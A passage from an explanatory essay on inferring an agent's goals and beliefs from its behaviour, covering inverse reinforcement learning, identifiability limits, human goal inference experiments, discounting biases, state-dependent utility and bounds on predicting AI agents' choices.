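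The proposer now meets him in a game that both know will never be repeated, so only F matters. If F is 0.15, she should offer slightly more than that. But suppose she began 90 per cent sure that F was 0.05. No number of the earlier games could have changed her mind. If she offers just over 0.05, she expects to keep about 0.95 with probability 0.9, or about 0.855 on average. If she offers just over 0.15, she expects to keep about 0.85. She therefore makes the low offer, and he rejects it. From this one rejection she learns that F is not 0.05, which she could not have learned from the earlier games.

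### Separating altruism from an agent's own reward

Other people's interests are another possible explanation of behaviour. A cook who fetches an onion for a colleague may enjoy fetching onions, or may want to help a colleague who cares about the soup. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to distinguish these explanations by watching the same agents with different partners. In a group of n agents, they write agent i's full reward as

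Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' own rewards),

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and λᵢ is now its altruism, not the weight on randomness. An agent with λᵢ = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative λᵢ wants the others to do badly.

A new partner changes the environment, because what happens next depends on the partner's actions too. It also changes whose interests the agent takes into account. With one partner, the observer could overestimate an agent's altruism and compensate by adjusting its estimates of the agents' own rewards, but the same adjustment would fail with another partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents know each other's rewards and that each is equally altruistic towards all the others. They prove that n + 1 agents are then enough to determine every agent's altruism exactly, and its own reward up to a constant, if each agent appears in two groups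 and the groups pass Rolland and colleagues' rank test.

The first test used random three-player games with 512 states. Four agents played in all four possible groups, and the methods used a total of 200 runs of 1,000 steps. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the best method had an error of 0.024 for altruism, compared with 0.352 when the same number of runs came from one group. The other method improved much less, from 0.059 to 0.040, so the benefit of extra groups depends on how a method uses them.

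The second test used a simulated kitchen where three slightly hostile cooks worked in pairs. Observing all three pairs instead of one reduced the best method's error from 0.076 to 0.008 for altruism, and from 0.225 to 0.016 for the cooks' own rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with any chosen level of altruism. The partners based on all three pairs behaved almost exactly as the true rewards required. With a rival method that learned from a single pair, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the cook and sometimes harmed him.

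The cooks were programs whose mistakes followed the same formula as those of an entropy-regularised agent. The best method doesn't require agents to follow that formula exactly, but it assumes they approximately do, and people may not.

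## Can goals be inferred without assuming how rational the agent is?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions, either perfectly or with mistakes that follow a known formula. Observers rarely know this about people. A chess player who leaves her queen undefended may be trying to lose, or she may have overlooked a threat. We can choose between these explanations only if we have some idea of how well she plays.

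In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone can't rule out any goal if the agent's degree of rationality is also unknown. They also proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out some absurd ones.

### Splitting a policy in two

A planner is a map from reward functions to policies. It contains everything about how an agent pursues its goal, including its rationality and its biases. If the planner is p and the reward is R, the agent's policy is π = p(R). The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it.

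Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward is. Observing a policy therefore rules out no reward if the planner is unknown, whereas a noisy agent's policy determines the reward up to one free number for each state if the planner is known.

Suppose an agent always stays at Home and always leaves the Office. These five pairs of planner and reward all produce its behaviour:

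| Planner | Home, stay | Home, go | Office, stay | Office, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best long-term plan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses the worst long-term plan | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the reward and always acts this way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

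The top row is the natural explanation, and the row below it reverses both the goal and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. In the "indifferent" pair, the agent wants nothing and acts out of habit. In the "greedy" pair, it gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does. The last pair is the negative of the greedy one, so the agent gets a reward of -1 for whatever it does and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

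Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem. The greedy planner with its old rewards might wrongly predict what the agent does when a driver brings it straight back Home. But the observer can add rewards that fit the new behaviour, because the theorem still applies to the longer policy.

This ignorance could be costly for a helper that acts on the agent's behalf. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best possible total reward and the total that the policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy π the helper follows,

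max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the left side takes the worst reward for π and the right side takes the worst combination of any policy π′ and any reward.

For example, suppose the helper starts at Home, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.5. Totals then lie between −2 and 2, so the largest possible regret is 4, and the theorem guarantees that some reward gives the helper a regret of at least 2. The worst case is higher in this example. A helper that always takes the same action in each place can have a regret of 4, because the true reward might be −1 for those actions and 1 for the others. A helper that chooses at random can limit the worst case to 2.5. The theorem does not show that such rewards are likely.

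The choice of planner also affects what counts as manipulation. If a misleading advert makes someone buy a product, she may have wanted it, or the advert may have overridden her judgement without changing her goal. Both explanations fit her behaviour with and without the advert.

### Does simplicity help?

Other sciences have a similar problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists usually prefer simple ones. Perhaps the right pair of planner and reward is the simplest one.

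Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. If a planner and a reward fit the policy π, applying the planner to the reward gives π. A program that produces the pair therefore needs only a short addition to produce π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π.

Conversely, a short addition turns a program for the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, we add a reward function that runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 otherwise, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits the policy.

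How short these additions are depends on the programming language. We could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is a single "0" and every other pair needs an extremely long one. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem, so Armstrong and Mindermann define the term for their own purpose. They call a language c-reasonable if converting a fitting pair into any of the degenerate pairs, or reversing both the planner and the reward of a pair, lengthens the shortest program by at most c. The proof then converts the simplest fitting pair into a degenerate pair, whose shortest program is at most c longer than the minimum.

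For the same reason, reversing a sensible pair changes its complexity by at most c. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish an agent that pursues a goal well from an agent that has the opposite goal and fails at it completely.

A difference of c may still matter. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. A particular language might therefore make the sensible pair more probable than its reverse. But that difference in probability would come from the language, since the agent's behaviour is the same under both pairs.

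Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. The greedy pair looks inefficient because its planner has to run the whole policy once for every available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time doesn't exclude this pair if the planner can read the reward's program, since the planner can then detect that the reward is built from the policy and run the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the agent acts out of habit at Home and greedily at the Office.

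### What remains a conjecture

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue informally that the sensible pair is more complex, but they label that claim a conjecture.

They point out that a sensible account of a person has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, how much people would pay for goods depended partly on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of the effect for each good. But any program for the person's policy has to reproduce these effects too, so the detail alone doesn't make the sensible pair more complex than the degenerate ones.

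The sensible pair must therefore contain information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one account over the others therefore takes extra information, but perhaps not much, since ten bits are enough to pick one account out of a thousand.

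If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs over the sensible one. If it is false, all these pairs are about equally simple, and the observer still has no reason to choose the sensible one.

A person's goals might also be in the planner rather than the reward. The shortest program for their policy might itself work by planning towards goals. The indifferent planner would then contain that whole program, including the goals, while the reward paired with it would still be zero.

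### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation or a preference for simple explanations. These assumptions, which they call normative, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

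One such assumption could concern the agent's internal workings. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites.

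If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This would work only if the variable labelled "cards" really represented the cards. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but that would assume she acts sensibly on what she knows.

Another option is to learn people's biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties. It also needs assumptions. An observer could learn the planner from tasks whose reward she already knows, or assume that the planner is close to noisily rational. GRAIL, a 2026 method, similarly needs demonstrations already labelled with their goals.

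Knowing the reward in some tasks does avoid the theorem, because that knowledge doesn't come from behaviour. If we know that a chess player is trying to win one game, we can learn which threats she tends to miss, then use that to interpret another game in which we don't know what she wants. This works only if she plays equally well in both.

### How people infer goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether a simple set of assumptions could reproduce people's judgements. Their model treats an agent as a Boltzmann-rational planner that pays a small cost for every step until it reaches its goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

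P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze containing three possible goals, A, B and C. The researchers told them that the dot was a member of an intelligent alien species. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in the position of C, the dot's path and whether the wall in the middle had a gap.

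In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four paths to a single visible goal, then judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place. One route was direct, and the other included a detour that might have a purpose.

Baker and colleagues compared people's average judgements with three versions of the model and a simple rule of thumb. These are the correlations, cross-validated to avoid rewarding models for flexibility:

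| Assumption about the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The goal can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the agent last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. It failed mainly when the last step fit goals A and B equally well but the alien had earlier walked around a wall with a gap in it. In those cases, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The rule of thumb didn't use the earlier steps, so it gave the two goals about equal ratings.

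The fitted models also illustrate how the same behaviour can be explained by either a noisy planner or a change of goal. If the goal is fixed, any detour has to be a mistake, so the best fit in the first experiment had a very noisy planner (β = 0.5). When the goal could change, some detours could be explained as changes of mind, and the best fit had a less noisy planner (β = 2). An alien that turns round halfway may be erratic or may have a new goal, so what the observer assumes about its planner affects what she infers about its goal, and vice versa.

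Enough intermediate stops can explain any path, so Baker and colleagues gave goals with extra stops a lower prior probability. This preference for simplicity was useful, although simplicity failed in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. People, like the model, inferred a stop only when the alien made a large detour or passed through the same place from several starting points. This works because the model's planner is always roughly efficient. An observer who can also change the planner can explain detours without adding stops.

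The model assumes that longer paths are less desirable, that agents usually choose better actions, that their moves work as intended and that they know the layout of the maze. Participants' judgements fitted these assumptions, although nobody had told them all of this. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which infants aged six to twelve months expected moving shapes to take efficient routes to their goals. These early expectations support the idea that people share normative assumptions.

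But the experiments tested whether people's judgments match the model's, not whether those judgments are right about real agents. The participants all came from one university's subject pool, and the researchers told them to expect an intelligent agent. In the second experiment, the instructions added that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". The best-fitting planner was noisier in that experiment than in the first, and Baker and colleagues suggest that this wording and the harder task may both have contributed.

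### When a known bias helps

People are often inconsistent about the future. All the earlier models use exponential discounting, which means a constant discount factor. Behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), fits people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the step after that brings a reward of 30.

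With k equal to 1, the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. After joining, exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and she now prefers to go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

What she does depends on how she handles the reversal. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent:

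- A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it joins and exercises.
- A naive agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, so it joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees the change and goes home without joining.

All three have the same reward and the same discounting. An observer who sees someone go home without joining therefore can't tell whether she is sophisticated and would gain 30 from exercise, or resolute and would gain less than 27. Offering her a contract that commits her to exercising would show which she is, because a sophisticated agent would accept it and a resolute one would refuse.

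If the observer knows the bias, though, it can give her extra information. Suppose she knows both costs but not the benefit b. A resolute agent that joins and exercises reveals only that b is more than 27. A naive agent that joins and then goes home reveals that b is between 27 and 32, because joining shows that b/3 is more than 9 and going home shows that b/2 is less than 16. *Irrationality can help reward inference*, by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, is a 2019 paper on this subject.

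An observer who doesn't know about the bias would misread the same behaviour. If she assumes the agent is consistent, she has to explain why it pays for a membership it doesn't use, and may conclude that it enjoys being a member.

Even an observer who knows the agent's bias may not learn what would be best for the agent. Skalse and Abate studied noisy versions of the three agents in environments where every run ends after a limited number of steps. They proved that the policies of the naive and sophisticated agents determine the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, which doesn't affect predictions of the same agent in the same environment. But in nearly all of these environments, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under consistent, exponential discounting. The exception is when the discount factor equals the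 agent's own weight on the next step, which is 1/2 for the gym member. Even this exception fails in some environments, because her later weights don't follow the same pattern.

### How wrong can the model of the agent be?

No realistic model of a person is exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. In their more general study, Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for the standard models. An error is tolerable if the reward that the observer infers is always equivalent to the true one for her purpose:

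| The observer assumes the agent is | Tolerable errors if she wants the best policy | Tolerable errors if she wants to rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

An observer using a Boltzmann-rational model can find the best policy whatever pattern the agent's mistakes follow, as long as the mistakes are rarer than the best actions. But a strong bias can make a mistake the most common choice, and the observer will then conclude that it is the agent's goal.

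An entropy-regularised agent can break this condition too. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while another gives 0.5 and leads to a choice between two final actions that give no reward. Without discounting, and with a weight of 1 on entropy, the second action is worth 0.5 + ln 2, about 1.19, so the agent prefers it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the second action brings more reward.

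None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is even slightly wrong, the observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 away from the true one, on their distance scale from 0 to 1.

In practice, a small mistake can be much less harmful. Take the commuter from the previous section who has a discount factor of 0.9, stays at Home with probability 2/3 and leaves the Office with probability 3/7. Suppose the observer correctly assumes that staying is worth 0 in both places. Her conclusions then depend on the discount factor she uses:

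| Assumed discount factor | Reward for leaving Home | Reward for going home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | −2.08 | 1.10 |
| 0.89 | −1.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | −0.85 | −0.13 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, she would wrongly conclude that the commuter dislikes going home and that the best policy at the Office is to stay there, but with 0.89 she would be nearly right. The theorem's result is more pessimistic because it applies when she can't assume anything about the reward for staying, so she can't exclude potentials in the hundreds or thousands. Shaping with a potential of 1,000 at the Office has no effect on an agent with a factor of 0.89, but for an agent with a factor of 0.9 it acts like a penalty of 10 for every arrival there.

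In 2023, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan also studied how sensitive reward inference is to a wrong model of the agent. They measured the error by the Euclidean distance between two lists of rewards, and assumed that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have several best-fitting rewards, and that two rewards can be close by this measure but have very different consequences. For example, one agent might get 0.001 for staying at Home and another −0.001, and both get 0 for every other action. The lists are almost identical, but the first agent does best by staying at Home and the second by avoiding staying there.

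The same example shows why small errors in an observed policy can matter. If both agents are Boltzmann-rational with β equal to 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, they stay at Home with probabilities of about 0.5004 and 0.4998. An observer who was wrong by a tenth of a percentage point could mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness. They add that their proof relies on almost indifferent agents, which are unlikely in practice and which an observer could exclude by setting a minimum size for the rewards.

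There is some experimental evidence that better models of the agent help. According to Skalse and Abate, a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues using many models from behavioural psychology found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate one reduced them.

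## What if the agent's beliefs are unknown too?

So far we have assumed that the agent knows where its actions lead, but even a perfectly rational agent may act on false beliefs. A commuter who stays at Home may dislike the Office, or she may want to go there but believe that the road is closed.

Some economists have tried to avoid the question by talking only about choices, never about what people want or believe. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that the concept of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He agrees that theories should be testable but denies that this requires economists to avoid subjective states. The problem is clear in games, such as when two friends lose each other in a town and one of them goes to the station. She may like the station, or she may prefer the café but expect her friend to be at the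 station. We can't tell which from her choice unless we know what she expects.

Markov decision processes have the same ambiguity. Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards of an entropy-regularised agent includes the probabilities of the next state. These should be the probabilities the agent believes, because it uses them to plan. Whatever the agent believes, the formula gives a reward that explains its policy. For example, the commuter stays at Home with probability 0.8. If she believes that a driver will always bring her straight back, her policy implies that leaving has a reward 1.39 lower than staying. If she believes that there is no driver, leaving may have the higher reward.

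### The same bets, different beliefs

The usual way to measure someone's beliefs from her choices is to offer her bets. Suppose a football fan is indifferent between a bet that pays £10 if the home team wins and one that pays £10 if it doesn't. This seems to show that she gives the home team an even chance of winning.

But perhaps she thinks that the home team has only one chance in four, and money is worth three times as much to her after a home win, when she will be out celebrating. Let u₁ be the utility of what a bet pays after a home win, and u₂ the utility of what it pays after any other result. Then

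0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ = 0.25(2u₁) + 0.75(⅔u₂).

The left side is the bet's expected utility under the first account, and the right side is its expected utility under the second. They are equal for every bet, so the two accounts rank all bets the same way.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general version. Let p(s) be the probability of each state of the world s, and let f(s) be what an act f brings in that state. If no state has probability zero, then for any other probabilities q that are also positive everywhere,

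Σ p(s) u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) [p(s)/q(s)] u(f(s)).

We can therefore attribute to the fan any probability of a home win strictly between 0 and 1, as long as we adjust her utilities to match.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem seems to rule this out. According to *Context-dependent Utilities*, preferences that satisfy his postulates determine a unique probability, and a utility function up to a linear transformation. Two of the postulates limit how far utility can depend on the state. One requires the ranking of prizes to be the same in every state, which rules out an agent who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses only when it rains. The other requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on.

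The fan satisfies both postulates on either account. She prefers £20 to £10 after any result, and multiplying her utilities by a positive number doesn't change that. The two accounts imply the same choices, so no condition on her choices could exclude only one of them. Savage's probability is unique only if we also assume that a prize has the same utility in every state. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls this assumption a convention that the axioms don't imply.

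Under this convention, the probabilities we infer can even depend on the choice of currency. Suppose a dollar will be worth one pound if some event happens and half a pound if it doesn't, and a trader is indifferent between winning $10 in the first case and $10 in the second. We infer that she gives the event a probability of 1/2 if we assume that dollars have the same utility in both cases, but 1/3 if we assume that pounds do.

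### Influence and hypothetical lotteries

More evidence can separate the two accounts of the fan. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays £10 whatever the result, and then gets a chance to help the home team. The ticket gives her an extra reason to help if money is worth more to her after a home win, but not if it is worth the same to her after every result.

Decision theorists call this kind of influence moral hazard. According to Baccelli, most of them think that choices can reveal an agent's beliefs only if the agent has such influence. He argues that choices can reveal beliefs without it if the agent follows certain rules other than maximising expected utility.

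Another option is to ask the agent about hypothetical lotteries with a stated probability for each result. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds preferences over such lotteries to preferences over ordinary acts. If the two sets of preferences agree about prizes within each state, together they determine the probabilities the agent assigns to the states, even if utility depends on the state. This helps only if the agent can answer questions about situations she may never face.

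### Known goals, unknown beliefs

Bellot and colleagues study how to predict agents in new environments when the observer sees the utility that the agent is trying to maximise, on a scale from 0 to 1, but not the agent's beliefs. They represent those beliefs by a structural causal model, which has a rule for computing each variable from other variables and hidden factors, along with probabilities for the hidden factors. To work out the effect of fixing a variable, we replace its rule with a constant and leave the other rules unchanged.

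One approach is to assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment, and that the observer has seen it try every decision, perhaps while it was still exploring. The agent may still have false beliefs about what would happen if something other than its decision changed.

Their example is a medical program that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the program nor the observer can see. During training, two types have good blood pressure and three have poor blood pressure. The program then has to treat patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure good. Two world models fit all the training data:

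| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Treatment that works in training | Treatment that works with the drug, first model | Treatment that works with the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | A | A | A |
| 2 | Poor | A | Neither | B |
| 3 | Poor | B | A | B |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | A | B |
| Share cured by A | | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Share cured by B | | 40% | 20% | 80% |

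A program with the first model would choose A for the new patients, and one with the second would choose B. The observer can't tell which model the program has. Its preference for A during training doesn't help, because any grounded program would have shown the same preference.

### How much can the observer rule out?

Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap between two decisions as the difference in the utility the agent expects from them. Forty per cent of the patients already had good blood pressure. Treatment A cured all of them and treatment B cured half, which gives A a lead of 0.2. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment if they had good blood pressure, so the program could believe anything about that.

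In the worst case for A, the program believes that B would cure all of those patients and A none, so the gap in favour of A is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. In the worst case for B, it believes the reverse, so the gap in favour of B is −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other has a positive gap even in its worst case. Neither does, so she can't rule out either.

An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two possible decisions.

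Theorem 1 covers any change that fixes some variables at known values. In words, the observer can rule out a decision exactly when the lowest utility that the agent could expect from some other decision is higher than the highest utility it could expect from this one. Let z be the fixed values and c what the agent sees before deciding. Suppose the agent took decision d in every training case. Let k be the share of cases with both z and c, y the average utility in those cases, and r the share in which the variables did not have the values z. The lowest and highest expected utilities are then

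L(d) = yk / (k + r),

U(d) = (yk + r) / (k + r).

The values of k, y and r can differ between decisions. The observer can rule out a decision d* exactly when L(d) > U(d*) for some other decision d.

To calculate L, we assume that, once the variables are fixed, all the cases counted in r would look like c to the agent and have a utility of 0. For U, we assume the same, but with a utility of 1. In the medical example, the program receives no information before deciding, so both denominators are 1. L is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, while U is 1 for A and 0.8 for B. These values give the gaps of −0.4 (0.4 − 0.8) and −0.8 (0.2 − 1).

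The observer can predict more when the new situation was common in training. Suppose each treatment worked as well as before on patients with good blood pressure, but those patients made up more than two thirds of the total. A's lead among them would then outweigh anything the program could believe about the rest, so the observer could rule out B.

### Better and worse bounds

Other assumptions change what the observer can conclude about the program:

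| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of A | Lowest gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| The program is grounded, and the drug makes all blood pressure good | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the program's predictions may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The drug isn't used, but 90% of the new patients have good blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but not what | −1 | −1 |

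The values in the second row come from a random search through possible beliefs. A direct calculation gives slightly worse values, −0.6 and −0.9. In the last row, the data don't help at all, since −1 is the lowest possible gap. Bellot and colleagues prove that this always happens when nobody knows how a variable will change.

Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the bounds, because the observer can use the tightest lower limit for one decision and the tightest upper limit for the other. Knowledge of the causal structure also helps. If the program knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, it must expect the new patients to respond like those who already had good blood pressure. It therefore expects A to cure everyone and B to cure half, so the observer can predict that it will choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds also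 improve under a weaker assumption, that blood pressure and recovery share no hidden cause once we take a third variable into account.

These bounds are for an observer with unlimited data, and they don't cover systems with feedback, where a variable can affect its own causes.

### What the agent believes about fairness and harm

Observers may also want to know whether an agent believes its decisions are fair. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if its expected utility would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. If the decision has an average utility of 0.7 for people in her group, the agent may believe that belonging to the other group would have changed that utility by anything from −0.7 to +0.3.

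This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so the agent's behaviour can never show that it believes a decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is even close to fair.

Beliefs about harm are easier to infer. Here, a decision harms someone if a different decision would have left her better off. Suppose one treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and another cures 40 per cent, and the observer knows only these cure rates. A grounded agent must believe that choosing the weaker treatment harms at least 20 per cent of patients, and may believe that this choice harms up to 60 per cent. The data limit these beliefs because the agent has tried both treatments, whereas nobody has changed a person's group to see what happens.

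### Learning beliefs from competence

An observer can learn much more about an agent's beliefs if she can vary its situation and tell it about each change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of an agent that wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works. The observer sets this variable to 1 with probability α and looks for the value of α at which the agent switches treatments.

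For example, suppose the first treatment can work only when the variable is 1, and the second only when it is 0. If the agent switches at α = 0.4, then

0.4 × (first treatment's cure rate) = 0.6 × (second treatment's cure rate),

so it believes that the first treatment is 1.5 times as effective when it can work. This conclusion depends on knowing the agent's goal. An agent that thought the treatments equally effective, but valued a cure by the first one 1.5 times as much, would switch at the same point.

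Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already used such switching points to prove a general theorem. If an agent does almost as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes, an observer who knows its utility can use its choices to infer an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect that utility.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and receives its goal as an instruction. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as "go to the Office, then return Home", or a choice between sequences. The agent can be imperfect, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

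The method works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the road is unreliable, and an attempt to leave Home succeeds with probability 0.7. The observer doesn't know this number, but she tells the agent to make ten attempts and achieve either of two results:

- at most r of the attempts succeed;
- more than r succeed.

She sets up the task so that the agent's actions show which result it is aiming for, and repeats it with different values of r. When r is 6, the first result's probability is 0.35, so a competent agent aims for the second. When r is 7, the first result's probability is 0.62, so the agent switches. The observer can infer from this switch alone that the probability that an attempt succeeds is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the range would be about 0.01 wide.

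An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 would still switch at the same point, because the wrong choice would reduce its chance of success by more than a third. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could choose either result at both values of r, so the observer would learn less.

If P is the true probability of a transition and the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

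√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7, a failure rate of 0.9 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.2. If the goals can have up to 10,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.02. An agent that usually fails at very long tasks can therefore still reveal a lot about its environment.

In contrast, an agent that can pursue only immediate goals reveals no useful limits on these probabilities, even if it achieves those goals perfectly. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

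Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length.

What the method recovers is the true environment, which the agent must have learned about in order to be competent. If we assume instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, even if they are false. I find the first version more useful for testing a machine, because we can measure its competence, at least roughly. (Measuring the failure rate exactly would require knowing the best possible chance of success, which depends on the environment.)

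An observer who can look inside the agent may need fewer goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, an unfinished draft by Letcher, Richardson and Foerster, proves that an agent's exact action values for as many goals as there are states almost always determine the transition probabilities. If each action has only one outcome, a single goal is almost always enough.

### When neither is known

If the observer knows the agent's beliefs about its environment, she can use IRL to narrow down its goal, and enough different environments can determine that goal up to a constant. If she knows the goals and the agent is competent at enough of them, she can recover its beliefs. As Levine points out, she can't recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. Philosophers who ask how we could interpret a complete stranger face the same difficulty.

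The football fan's bets still reveal how much weight she gives to money after each result, which is her probability multiplied by her utility. These weights are enough to predict all her bets on the match, and may even be enough after some kinds of news. For example, if she hears that a player is injured and halves the odds of a home win, both accounts still predict the same bets.

Other news makes the accounts predict different choices. Suppose a source she trusts completely tells her that the chance of a home win is exactly 50 per cent. Suppose also that, for any given result, her utility is proportional to the money she wins. She can choose a bet that pays £10 after a home win or one that pays £20 after any other result. If she always thought the chance was even, she will take the £20 bet. If she had thought it was one in four, she will take the £10 bet, because she now thinks the chance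 is even but still values money three times as much after a home win.

The observer may be unsure of the medical program's goal as well as its beliefs. Suppose the program tries to maximise its own idea of health, and the observer sees only a biomarker. If a good biomarker means health by the program's standard at least 90 per cent of the time, Bellot and colleagues' bounds on the preference gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the biomarker relates to the program's idea of health, both bounds fall to −1, and the training data no longer help her predict which treatment the program will choose.

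## Can behaviour show that a system has a goal at all?

We have assumed so far that every agent has a goal, even when the observer knows neither the goal nor the agent's beliefs. A clock does the same thing every second, but few people would say it has a goal.

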